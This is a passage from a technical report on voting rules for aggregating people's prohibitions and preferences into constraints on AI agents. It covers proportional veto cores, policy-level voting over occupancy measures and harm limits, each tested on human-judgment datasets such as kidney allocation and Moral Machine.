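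A designer could instead derive the weights from votes, setting $r_i$ to the number of groups that support a ban minus the number that oppose it. If the bans are not linked, the program adopts exactly those with more supporters than opponents. Otherwise, it finds a consistent list that overrules the fewest individual votes. In the break-room case, each premise gets a weight of $+1$ and the conclusion gets $-1$. The lists of groups A, B and C then tie for the highest total, 1, so the designer still has to pick a group.

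## Veto rules for minorities, proved and tested on human judgments

Group B's 70 members decided everything when each person had one vote, but the 30 people in groups A and C outvoted them when each group had one vote. A proportional veto is a compromise in which a tenth of the people can block about a tenth of the options, whatever everyone else wants. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules that build on this idea.

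In Dong and colleagues' model, every voter assigns each option a value and accepts those that meet the voter's own minimum standard. A rule turns these reports into a list of permitted options, which can include every option or none. A separate process then picks from the list. This suits an agent that maximizes reward within constraints, because the vote settles only what is off limits. Dong and colleagues consider three reasons to leave an option off the list: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

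Their work belongs to a project, led by Markus Brill and funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), that set out to combine people's conflicting views about acceptable risk into specifications for a "gatekeeper AI" that would limit the risks from other AI agents. It is one of six projects that ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program chose to study how the technology can fit with society's values and institutions. The funding call offered the six teams a total of £3.4 million for up to 18 months. ARIA has since changed the program's direction and cancelled a planned £18 million award for machine learning work on a general-purpose system, so it's unclear whether such a gatekeeper will ever use these rules.

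### One threshold for every option

The simplest rule permits option $c$ if at least a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ voters accept it. Writing $s_c$ for the number who do, the condition is $s_c \geq \alpha n$. Dong and colleagues prove that a rule has this form exactly when it meets four conditions:

- *Independence of other candidates*: the verdict on an option depends only on who accepts that option.
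- *Equality*: two options get the same verdict if every voter values them equally.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter who casts which ballot.
- *Approval monotonicity*: an option never drops off the list because one more voter lowers their standard enough to accept it.

Apart from equality, these are essentially the conditions behind Endriss and Grandi's quota rules, which can set a different quota for each option. Equality makes all options share one threshold. To see why, imagine ballots on which every voter values $c$ and $d$ equally but accepts or rejects $d$ as on the original ballots. Equality requires the same verdict on $c$ and $d$ here, and independence requires the verdict on $d$ to match the original one.

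The union rule is the case $\alpha = 1$, in which everyone must accept an option. The intersection rule is $\alpha = 1/n$, so one accepting voter is enough. Requiring $q$ votes to forbid an option corresponds to $\alpha = (n-q+1)/n$. At $\alpha = 0$ the rule permits even options that nobody accepts.

Under any threshold, veto power is all or nothing. With 100 voters and $\alpha = 1/2$, a coalition needs 51 members to block everything, and with even one fewer it can't be sure of blocking anything. Under the union rule, any one person can block everything. A threshold also treats 30 people who mildly dislike an option for unrelated reasons the same as 30 who all rank it near the bottom.

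### Moulin's proportional veto core

Hervé Moulin proposed a graduated veto in 1981. It grew out of a procedure in which $n$ people take turns crossing out one of $n+1$ proposals. For a coalition $S$, let $B_S(c)$ be the set of options that every member prefers to $c$, and let $\mu$ measure a set's share of all options. The coalition blocks $c$ if

$$\mu(B_S(c)) > 1 - \frac{|S|}{n}.$$

A coalition of 30% of the voters can block an option if they all rank the same set of more than 70% of the options above it. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no coalition blocks.

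Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, give an example with five voters and six options.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | w, v, x, y, u, z |
| 2 | w, v, z, u, x, y |
| 3 | w, z, x, y, u, v |
| 4 and 5 | v, z, u, x, y, w |

A voter can block an option alone if they prefer more than 80% of the options to it. Each voter prefers five sixths of the options to their last choice, so each can block that choice, which removes v, w, y and z. Voters 2, 4 and 5 all prefer v, z and u to x. These are half of the options, and a coalition of three needs more than 40%, so these voters can block x too. Only u remains, although w is the first choice of three of the five voters.

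Whether this is a good result depends on what the voters are choosing. Kondratev and Ianovski think there is a good case for w if the options are presidential candidates. But if w is an environmental treaty that countries may refuse to join, voters 4 and 5 will refuse. A strongly held prohibition seems more like the treaty.

Moulin showed that any rule that gives voters more than proportional veto power will sometimes leave no options. For example, if each of ten voters could block 11% of the options, together they could block all of them. Moulin's proportional veto core always contains at least one option.

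That guarantee depends on the coalition preferring the *same* set of options. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, show that otherwise every option could be blocked. Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Each voter can block their last choice, which rules out c and a. If it were enough for each member to prefer *some* option to b, the two could also block b together, even though one wants a and the other wants c.

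The core can also be too large to narrow the choice much. Kondratev and Ianovski report that when rankings are random, the core approaches half of all options as the number of voters grows.

### Vetoes only for people who object

Moulin's core uses only rankings, so it can remove options that every voter accepts. If the two voters in the last example accept all three options, each still blocks their last choice, and only b remains. The *disapproval veto core* also requires every member of the blocking coalition to reject the option, so it permits all three options here.

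Dong and colleagues prove that any rule that protects minorities in an accountable way must block at least the options that the disapproval veto core blocks. Their proof assumes three conditions. The rule must identify the coalitions responsible for each exclusion, using only those coalitions' own ballots. When the electorate splits into two camps with opposite rankings and the minority rejects everything, the minority must be able to block its worst options in proportion to its size. A coalition must also keep its veto if a member comes to accept other options or to rank more of them above the blocked one. Such changes can turn the two-camp case into any set of ballots on which the disapproval veto core blocks an option, so the rule must block that option too.

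However, the disapproval veto core can permit an option that everyone rejects. Suppose there are three voters and four options, p, q, r and t. Each voter accepts two of p, q and r, rejects t, and rejects the remaining option even more strongly. Each of p, q and r has two supporters, but its lone opponent can block it, because that voter prefers 75% of the options to it and a single voter needs more than 67%. Each voter prefers only 50% of the options to t, any two voters agree on only 25%, and all three agree on none. No coalition can therefore block t, so the rule permits only t. Dong and colleagues use a general version of this example against Moulin's core, and the added condition doesn't fix the problem because it only removes vetoes.

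One remedy is to raise every coalition's veto power from $|S|/n$ to $\omega|S|/n$. With $\omega = 2$, more than half of the voters can block anything they all reject, so every permitted option has the support of at least half. But this also doubles the veto power of every small minority.

The *approval-weighted veto core* instead compares the objectors with the number of people who accept the option. A coalition whose members all reject $c$ blocks it if

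$$\frac{|S|}{s_c} > 1 - \mu(B_S(c)),$$

and the rule also removes any option that nobody accepts. If most voters reject $c$, they outnumber its supporters, so the left side is above 1 and they can always block it. For a small minority, the hardest case is when everyone else accepts $c$, which gives a guaranteed veto power of $|S|/(n-|S|)$.

The following table shows what 20 people out of 100 can block if they agree on the ranking and everyone else accepts everything. The counts are slightly below the percentages because the inequalities are strict.

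| Rule | Veto power of the 20 | Out of 10 options | Out of 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Disapproval veto core | 20% | 1 | 19 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 25% | 2 | 24 |
| Doubled budgets ($\omega = 2$) | 40% | 3 | 39 |
| Union rule | 100% | 10 | 100 |

Approval weighting also prevents an option from becoming permitted when another person who rejects it joins the vote, which can happen under fixed budgets. Suppose there are three voters and four options, and only one voter rejects x, ranking it last. Under the disapproval veto core, that voter blocks x because they prefer 75% of the options to it, more than the 67% required. If a fourth voter joins who rejects every option but dislikes x least, the first voter needs more than 75% and the newcomer can't help, so x becomes permitted. Under approval weighting, x still has two supporters, so the first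 voter's veto is as strong as before. This difference matters in practice. With doubled budgets, Dong and colleagues found that removing some objectors would have blocked a permitted option in 56 of 60 kidney allocation instances.

Approval weighting has a drawback when options outnumber voters. In the example with p, q, r and t, it permits nothing, even though two thirds of the voters accept each of p, q and r. Dong and colleagues note that permitting those three might also be reasonable if less protection is enough. With three groups and dozens of options, a proportional veto lets every group block something, so it is closer to the union rule than one might expect from a rule meant to protect minorities.

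### Comparing options with each other

The *disapproval Smith set* removes options because better ones exist. To compare $c$ with $d$, it counts the voters who accept $c$ and reject $d$, plus those who reject both but prefer $c$. It then does the same count for $d$ against $c$. If the count for $c$ is at least as large, $c$ does at least as well as $d$. The set contains every option that is linked to every other option by a chain in which each option does at least as well as the next. Voters who accept both options aren't counted, so a mild preference between two acceptable options can't remove either.

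An option that everyone accepts always beats one that somebody rejects, so the disapproval Smith set permits exactly the same options as the union rule whenever the union rule leaves at least one. When the union rule leaves none, the disapproval Smith set still permits at least one option, but it does not guarantee minorities any veto power. Dong and colleagues also apply the approval-weighted veto core and then the Smith set to the remaining options. This combination keeps the veto power of approval weighting and its one-half threshold, and it agrees with the union rule whenever the union rule leaves any options.

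The delivery robot's deadlock shows the difference. Suppose group C also forbids waiting, so it accepts only c. It ranks the options c, d, e, b, a, and each group has one vote.

| Rule | Permitted | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Union rule | nothing | none |
| Intersection rule | b, c, d, e | b, between two people talking |
| Majority threshold | c, d, e | c, behind a seated person |
| Disapproval veto core | c, d, e | c |
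| Disapproval Smith set | c, d, e | c |
| Approval-weighted veto core | d, e | d, sharing a lift |
| Doubled budgets | d | d |
| Approval-weighted core, then Smith set | d | d |

Group B rejects c and prefers three of the five options (60%) to it. The disapproval veto core requires 67% for one group out of three to block an option, so B can't block c under that rule. Under approval weighting, B can block c because it needs only more than 50% when two groups accept c. Group C can't block the lift because it prefers only one option to the lift.

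Raising the quota to majority rule made the robot break B's prohibition because C had forbidden one action too many. Under approval weighting, the robot instead breaks whichever of C's prohibitions C minds least. This seems a fairer way to resolve the deadlock, but it works only if the designer knows how C ranks the actions it never takes.

### Five datasets

Dong and colleagues ran the rules on human judgments and simulated ballots.

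| Dataset | Instances | Voters | Options | What a voter accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | people who rated AI answers | 4 answers to an ethical prompt | every answer they didn't flag as unacceptable |
| Political | 9 | participants in election surveys | candidates | the candidates they said they approved |
| Kidney | 60 | 301 survey respondents | 100 invented patients | patients who score above zero on the respondent's own weights |
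| Moral Machine | 60 | 137 countries, through learned moral weights | 100 random policies | its top 20% to 40%, or policies that share most of its strong views |
| Synthetic | 600 | 50 simulated voters | 5 | a random number of top choices, or all options within a set distance |

In the next table, the number before each slash is the count of instances where a rule permitted an option that fewer than half of the voters accepted. The number after the slash is the count of instances where the rule permitted an option that some coalition could have blocked with less than its proportional veto power.

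| Rule | CoVal | Political | Kidney | Moral Machine | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 37 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 115 |
| Disapproval veto core | 52 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 347 / 0 |
| Disapproval Smith set | 7 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 106 / 24 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The zeros for the approval-weighted core follow from the theorems, so they aren't independent evidence for it. The failures of the other rules are more informative. The majority threshold overrode a cohesive minority in 37 of the 60 kidney instances. The disapproval veto core did badly on the other test in all 60, because voters who reject the same patient often agree on little else and so can't form a coalition. In the median kidney instance, the least popular patient it permitted had the support of 8% of respondents. A rule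 that permits options whose average value exceeds the voters' average standard failed the two tests in 41 and 27 kidney instances.

CoVal is probably the closest of these datasets to a decision about what an AI system may do. But each prompt has only four answers, so even a person's last choice has only 75% of the options above it, and only coalitions of more than a quarter of the voters can use a proportional veto. The 50 minorities that the majority threshold overrode were therefore all between a quarter and half of the raters, and CoVal doesn't test whether these rules protect a minority of 5%.

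The yes-or-no answers are also weaker evidence than the counts suggest. In the kidney data, respondents stated how much different features mattered to them, but the researchers chose zero as the cutoff for acceptance. They also constructed the countries' acceptances in the Moral Machine data. The political surveys and CoVal contain people's own answers, but the surveyed voters often ranked a candidate they rejected above one they approved, and many ranked only their favorites.

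In the same data, at least one option was acceptable to everyone in 175 of the 319 CoVal instances and all 60 Moral Machine instances, but in none of the kidney, political or synthetic ones. Unanimity is often achievable for four answers to a prompt, but it never was when 301 people judged 100 patients, so an agent under the union rule would have had no permitted choice there.

### What learned prohibitions would have to supply

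Learned prohibitions only sort options into permitted and forbidden, but the veto rules also need each group's ranking of the options, including those it rejects. If a designer treated all permitted options as equally good and all forbidden ones as equally bad, strict groups would lose their vetoes. Under the disapproval veto core, a group with 20% of the vote would have to permit more than 80% of the options before it could block any of the others by itself.

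A learned cost function could fill the gap. If the learner estimates group $i$'s average cost $J_i(\pi)$ for each policy $\pi$ and a limit $\xi_i$, the designer can set

$$u_i(\pi) = -J_i(\pi), \qquad \tau_i = -\xi_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the group's value for a policy and $\tau_i$ its minimum standard. The group then accepts the policies within its limit and ranks the others by how far they exceed it. These rules compare costs only within a group, so the choice of units doesn't matter, as it did when the designer averaged the groups' limits.

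Demonstrations provide the least information about the ranking above the limit, where it matters most. The ideal network that Qadri and colleagues analyzed assigns infinite cost to every state no demonstrator visits, so its costs don't distinguish a group's worst option from one the group would grudgingly tolerate. Asking people to compare forbidden options would probably work better than extrapolating from their demonstrations.

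The rules also need the measure $\mu$, and if it is set by counting options, the result can depend on how the designer lists them. In the robot's deadlock, suppose the building has three identical lifts and the designer lists each as an option. B now prefers five of seven options to c, or 71%, which is enough to block c under the disapproval veto core. No group's preferences have changed, but the robot switches from passing behind the seated person to taking a lift.

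*k-Approval Veto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) weights each option by how many voters rank it among their top $k$. With $k = 1$, the three lifts would share the first-choice votes that one lift would have received. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes $k$ as setting the balance between majority power ($k = 1$) and minority protection ($k$ equal to the number of options, which gives Moulin's core). So a designer who wants protection against duplicate options may have to accept less protection for minorities. For agent policies, *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses volumes of sets of occupancy measures instead of counts.

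Dong and colleagues leave two other problems open. First, they assume that voters report truthfully, but a group may gain by misreporting. If A accepts the lift but would rather the robot waited, it can claim to reject the lift. Only B then accepts it, and under approval weighting the robot waits. The second problem is infinite sets of options, such as the policies of any agent that can randomize. A standard network flow algorithm quickly finds the permitted options in a finite list, but nobody knows how to compute the whole permitted region of a continuous set, or whether that region has a short description. The region may also be non-convex, so a single linear program generally can't find the best policy in it.

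### Finding one acceptable option among infinitely many

An agent may not need the whole region if it can find one option inside it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) does this for written statements. It starts from the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements a group might agree on. The machine samples 16 drafts, uses a model of each member to rank them, and keeps the winner under the Schulze rule, a majority-based voting method. It produces four winners this way, and the members then vote on those.

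Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze rule lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose a language model writes neutral statements 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. If a slight majority prefers the insult and voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze rule selects the insult. Under a proportional veto, any group of more than 1% of voters that ranks the neutral statements higher can block the insult.

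Here $\mu$ is the probability that the model produces a statement, so whoever chooses the model has considerable power. If the model wrote insults half the time, the same minority would need more than half of the votes to block them. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the distribution, and suggest drawing a random voter and generating a statement from that person's perspective.

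With infinitely many options, Moulin's core can be empty, so they allow a small slack $\varepsilon$. A coalition $S$ blocks $c$ only if

$$\mu(B_S(c)) > 1 - \frac{|S|}{n} + \varepsilon.$$

Some statements always survive, and their total probability is at least $\varepsilon$. To find one, the algorithm samples a batch of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter to strike out their least favorite until one remains. The number of samples and questions grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, no matter how many voters there are, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. But for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, the formula still requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many questions.

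Far smaller samples worked in simulations by Chooi and colleagues. A language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each, and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule picked a winner using only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then measured the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which that winner would survive among all 100 voters, so lower is better. On abortion, a proportional veto rule averaged 0.0008, the Schulze rule 0.011, and plurality voting 0.087. A randomly chosen statement averaged 0.061, and plurality did worse than random on all six topics.

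These figures rely on one model's estimates of how people disagree, and the method does not account for whether anyone finds the winning statement acceptable. It also returns a single option, whereas a constrained agent would usually need a list. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends Moulin's core to choosing a fixed number of options at once.

A language model can also write a compromise statement without a vote. For the mixed population, such statements did nearly as well as the veto rule's winners. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, the model's statements on abortion scored 0.28 (lower is better) if it was given only the topic and 0.11 if it was also given descriptions of 20 of the voters, while the veto rule scored 0.001. The model had apparently written compromises for the general population, and a vote among the people affected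 corrected for that.

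## Simulated agents that choose a policy by voting

An agent that can randomize has infinitely many policies, so nobody can rank them one by one. But the occupancy measures of all these policies form a solid shape, so volume can be used instead of counting policies. Alamdari and colleagues use this to hold elections among policies, with reward functions as the voters.

### Why adding up rewards fails

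In their setting, everyone faces the same situations, actions and transition probabilities, but each person $i$ has a different reward function $R_i$. The scale of a person's rewards can't be inferred from their behavior. Someone who always picks their best option would act the same way if their rewards were twice as large, so inverse reinforcement learning can't distinguish the two cases. This is a problem for the obvious way to combine the rewards, which is to add them up and find the policy with the highest total.

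| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B's reward | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Sum if A's rewards double | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |

In this example, route 3, a compromise, has the highest sum. If the learner happens to make A's rewards twice as large, route 1 has the highest sum instead, although A's demonstrations look the same either way.

Rankings don't have this problem, because doubling A's rewards leaves A's ranking unchanged. But there are far too many policies to rank. With 243 situations and six actions, there are $6^{243}$ deterministic policies alone, or about $10^{189}$.

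### Volume instead of rank

Alamdari and colleagues replace a policy's rank with the share of all policies that a person likes no better. Let $R_i(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ gives person $i$, and let $\mu$ again measure a set's share of all options, this time by volume:

$$\mu_i(\pi) = \mu(\{\pi' : R_i(\pi') \leq R_i(\pi)\}).$$

This is the probability that a policy drawn at random from the shape is no better for person $i$ than $\pi$. A designer can estimate it by drawing many policies and counting.

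Suppose a robot faces only one situation and can take three actions. A policy is then three probabilities that add up to one, and the possible policies form a triangle. If someone objects only to the third action, and $\pi$ uses it with probability $p$, then $\mu_i(\pi) = (1-p)^2$. A policy that takes this action a third of the time is at least as good for this person as 44% of all policies, and one that takes it 5% of the time is at least as good as 90%.

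### Three voting rules

*Max-quantile fairness* looks for the policy that maximizes the lowest $\mu_i$. The algorithm tries a share $q$ and computes the average reward each person needs for $\mu_i$ to reach $q$. A linear program then checks whether any policy gives everyone at least that much. If one does, the algorithm raises $q$; otherwise, it lowers $q$. Among the policies that pass at the final $q$, it picks the one with the highest total reward.

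Each check applies the union rule to soft constraints, since the policy must meet everyone's standard. The search relaxes all the standards together until some policy meets them. It measures the relaxation in shares of policies, so the units of reward don't matter.

*Alpha-approval* fixes a share $\alpha$ in advance. Each person approves of a policy if $\mu_i(\pi) \geq \alpha$, and the policy with the most approvals wins. To find it, Alamdari and colleagues use a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. After rescaling each person's average reward to run from 0 to 1, let $t_i$ be the level at which $\mu_i$ reaches $\alpha$. The program is

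$$\max_{\pi,\, a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i t_i \leq R_i(\pi), \quad a_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

The solver searches over occupancy measures, which keeps the constraints linear. If $a_i = 1$, the policy must meet person $i$'s standard. If $a_i = 0$, the constraint only requires the reward to be nonnegative, which is always true. The program therefore needs just one yes-or-no variable per person.

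Alpha-approval is a vote on whole policies in which each person applies a soft constraint. Person $i$ approves exactly the policies whose average cost to them, $1 - R_i(\pi)$, is at most $1 - t_i$. If the winning policy has $r$ rejections, the strictest quota that still permits any policy is to forbid those with at least $r+1$ rejections.

A designer could use the same device with learned constraints. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be group $i$'s learned cost and $\xi_i$ its limit, and require

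$$J_i(\pi) \leq \xi_i + M(1 - a_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \geq n - q + 1,$$

where $M$ is large enough to cancel the limit when $a_i = 0$. Maximizing the task reward under these constraints gives the best policy that a policy-level quota of $q$ permits. For a majority of thirty groups, one program with thirty yes-or-no variables replaces the direct method's 155 million linear programs. The solver may still have to try very many combinations in the worst case. A ban fits too, as a limit of zero.

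The *Borda count* picks the policy with the highest sum of $\mu_i(\pi)$. This is harder to compute because $\mu_i$ is an S-shaped function of person $i$'s reward. If the best policy lies on the upper, flattening part of everyone's curve, ordinary convex optimization can find it. Otherwise, a mixed-integer program can approximate each curve by a series of steps, with one binary variable per step per person.

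Alamdari and colleagues also adapt Moulin's proportional veto core. The $n$ people take turns removing their least favorite policies, each striking out roughly $1/n$ of all policies. Each turn adds one linear inequality, so the best remaining policy is easy to find.

### The 36.8% guarantee

There is always a policy that each person likes at least as much as $1/e$ (about 36.8%) of all policies, however many people there are and whatever they want. The proof uses the policy at the center of mass of the set of occupancy measures. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the center of mass of a convex body leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. For each person, the policies they like no better than the central one make up one side of such a cut.

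The central policy is the same whatever people's rewards are, so this is a weak guarantee. Max-quantile fairness can do much better when people's interests overlap.

Alamdari and colleagues say that the bound can't be improved, and give an example in which each person wants a different action. By their definition, that example actually allows about 63% when there are many actions. Reversing the preferences does give the bound. If each of $\ell$ people objects to a different one of $\ell$ actions, some action must have a probability of at least $1/\ell$, and for the person who objects to it the policy is as good as at most

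$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\ell}\right)^{\ell-1}$$

of all policies. This is 44% for three actions and falls toward 36.8% as $\ell$ grows. So the guarantee is weakest when somebody objects to every possible action, which is also when the union of outright bans leaves nothing.

### Where the vote becomes hard to compute

If $\alpha$ is at most $1/e$, everyone can approve of the same policy, and finding it is easy given a way to compute volumes. If $\alpha$ is above $7/8$, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard. At $\alpha = 1$, where people approve only of policies that are perfect for them, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than a $1/\sqrt{n}$ share of the largest possible number of approvals unless P = NP.

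To prove this, Alamdari and colleagues start from a network of people, some of whom are in conflict. Each conflict becomes a situation with two actions, one for each side. A policy is perfect for someone only if it chooses their action in every conflict they have, so no policy is perfect for both people in a conflict. The most popular policy therefore identifies the largest set of people with no conflicts among them, and finding that set is a well-known hard problem.

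Unfortunately, a ban also corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. In the three-action example, the robot can take the action someone objects to about 5% of the time under a 90% standard, and about 11% under an 80% standard. The policies that never take it form one edge of the triangle, and an edge has no area, so no standard below 100% can restrict the robot to those policies. A designer who wants bans has to state them directly, as in the program with learned limits.

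### The warehouse simulation

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that guards five warehouses and can inspect at most one at a time. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, so there are 243 possible situations. An uninspected warehouse gets one stage worse with a probability between 50% and 80%, and an inspection returns it to normal. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses and loses 100 to 250 points, multiplied by a random personal scale, for an incident at one of them. With five people, the scales range from 0.25 to 5.

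In the symmetric case, each of five people cares about a different warehouse, while in the other case, each of ten people cares about a random subset of the warehouses. The table gives averages over ten instances, after rescaling each person's result to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning that everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the results, so it is close to zero if anyone gets almost nothing.

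| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Help the worst-off first | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

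Summing the rewards almost ignored one person. Helping the worst-off first also did badly, because it compares unscaled rewards to decide who is worst off. With ten people, max-quantile fairness gave the most equal results. Its Nash welfare was slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. Every rule ran in under ten minutes, although sampling 500,000 policies to estimate the volumes took up to two hours.

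The random scales are certain to distort any rule that compares raw rewards. A designer could also remove the differences in scale by rescaling each agent's rewards to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up, but Alamdari and colleagues don't report that comparison. The results are good evidence that scale matters and that the voting rules are practical at this size, but weaker evidence that volumes work better than simple rescaling.

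*Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI*, a 2026 follow-up, achieves max-quantile fairness by repeatedly running ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method no longer needs a full list of situations and actions. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, a rerun of the ten-person test found that the original method's policy was as good for everyone as 99.9% of all policies. That figure is high because almost all randomly drawn policies did terribly. The new method instead compares a policy with mixtures of the people's own favorite policies. Its chosen policy was as good for everyone as about 88% of those mixtures, so the share depends on what the designer counts, as it did with the duplicate lifts.

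The simulation can't show whether any of this suits human prohibitions. The simulated people disagree about which warehouse matters most, but none of them regards an inspection as wrong, and one fewer incident is always some improvement. They also have exact reward functions, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when a learner misreads someone's behavior.

### Limits on harm

A designer could also maximize total welfare while limiting how much anyone loses. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyze this approach for a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two patients who need the same kidney.

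Each option has a list of features, and $d_z$ is the difference between the two lists in query $z$. Person $i$ has a list of weights $\theta_i$ and prefers the first option when $\theta_i \cdot d_z$ is positive. The model has its own weights $\theta$ and chooses the first option with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot d_z)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Its *impact* is

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\sigma(\theta \cdot d_z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) d_z\right].$$

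This lists how much of each feature the model's choices deliver on average, compared with flipping a coin. Suppose the first patient would gain 10 more years of life than the second but has waited 3 years less, and the model picks the first patient 90% of the time. The query then contributes $0.4 \times (10, -3) = (4, -1.2)$. Someone who weights a year of life at 1 and a year of waiting at 2 gains $4 - 2.4 = 1.6$. Someone who gives life the same weight but weights waiting at 5 loses 2.

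Person $i$'s welfare is $\theta_i \cdot \psi$, which is linear in the impact although it isn't linear in the model's weights. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so impacts play the same role here as occupancy measures do for policies. With a welfare weight $w_i$ and a minimum $b_i$ for each person, the best model solves

$$\max_{\psi} \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i \cdot \psi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_i \cdot \psi \geq b_i \text{ for every } i.$$

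Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the same solution maximizes total welfare with no harm limits if each person's weight is raised from $w_i$ to $w_i + \eta_i$. The extra weight $\eta_i$ is positive only for people who end up exactly at their minimum. A harm limit can therefore be implemented as a training protocol that gives these people's preferences more weight.

Suppose A and B each have a weight of 0.5, and the model faces only one kind of query. Choosing the first option over the second is worth 3 to A and −2 to B. Without limits, the model always chooses the first option, which leaves B 1 worse off than if the model chose by coin flip. If B may lose at most 0.4, the model can choose the first option at most 70% of the time. Enforcing this limit raises B's weight to 0.75, which makes A's weighted gain equal to B's weighted loss. Both options then score the same, so training on the new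 weights alone could still produce a model that breaks the limit. The designer also has to aim for the right impact, which is possible because each impact inside the shape corresponds to one set of model weights, and models can get as close as desired to impacts on the boundary.

A minimum of zero means that nobody does worse than under a coin flip. The designer could instead let each person lose at most, say, 5% of the most they could have gained. Neither limit depends on the scale of a person's preferences, but the total being maximized does. In this kind of model, the size of someone's weights partly reflects how consistently they answer, so a careless respondent counts for less in that total.

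To protect a group, the designer replaces $\theta_i$ with a weighted sum of the members' preferences. One member's gain can then offset another's loss, so the designer may want limits for subgroups too. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues give efficient algorithms for agents that act over many steps and must satisfy limits for a huge number of overlapping groups.

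### Harm limits on human judgments

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual weights to four sets of human choices. The table shows how often these weights predicted choices they hadn't been fitted to, and the average gap between the shares of people favoring each option. It also shows the welfare lost under a random dictatorship, which decides each query as a randomly chosen person would and gives nobody a reason to lie.

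| Data | Choices predicted | Average majority margin | Loss from random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Language model answers | 74.5% | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 79.5% | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 60.1% | 41 points | 41.8% |

In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features count in an option's favor but disagreed about how much. In the other two datasets, they often disagreed about whether a feature counts for or against an option, so harm limits probably matter more there.

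Wojtowicz and colleagues report how harm limits affect the spread of welfare only for the language model data, which covers 2,387 people. Without limits, some of these people did worse than under a coin flip, whether the model maximized total welfare, learned from everyone's pooled answers or followed a random dictatorship. Harm limits removed the losses beyond the chosen minimum, but average welfare fell as the limits tightened. A few people who were exactly at their minimum accounted for most of that drop.

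These people may have unusual values and the limits may rightly protect them, but some of their extreme preferences could be noise, because the researchers estimated 15 weights per person, in some cases from as few as 20 answers. A harm limit is based on a fitted model of a person's preferences, so how well it protects the person depends on how accurate the model is. For the Moral Machine data, the model predicts 60% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing, so the limit might protect the person very little.

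### Harm limits compared with prohibitions

A harm limit is a soft constraint on lost welfare, and setting one for each person applies the union rule to soft constraints. This approach falls between maximizing total welfare, which protects nobody in particular, and taking the union of outright bans. As long as nobody's minimum welfare is set above zero, a model that decides by coin flip satisfies everyone's limit, so at least one model is always permitted.

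The drawback is that people can be compensated for violations. If B regards the first option as forbidden, the harm limit in the example still lets the model choose it 70% of the time. If B also gains as much on a second, equally common kind of query as it loses on the first, its overall loss is zero, so the limit has no effect and the model can choose the forbidden option every time. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under welfare measures that favor equality, some randomized policy is always at least as good as the best deterministic one. Like the lotteries, this doesn't help B, because it helps only people who judge the agent by its average behavior.

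People can also exaggerate their losses. If B claims a loss of 2.5 when the true loss is 2, keeping the reported loss within 0.4 lowers the model's 70% to 66%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorships and separate votes on each query reward honesty, but they do not prove this for harm limits.

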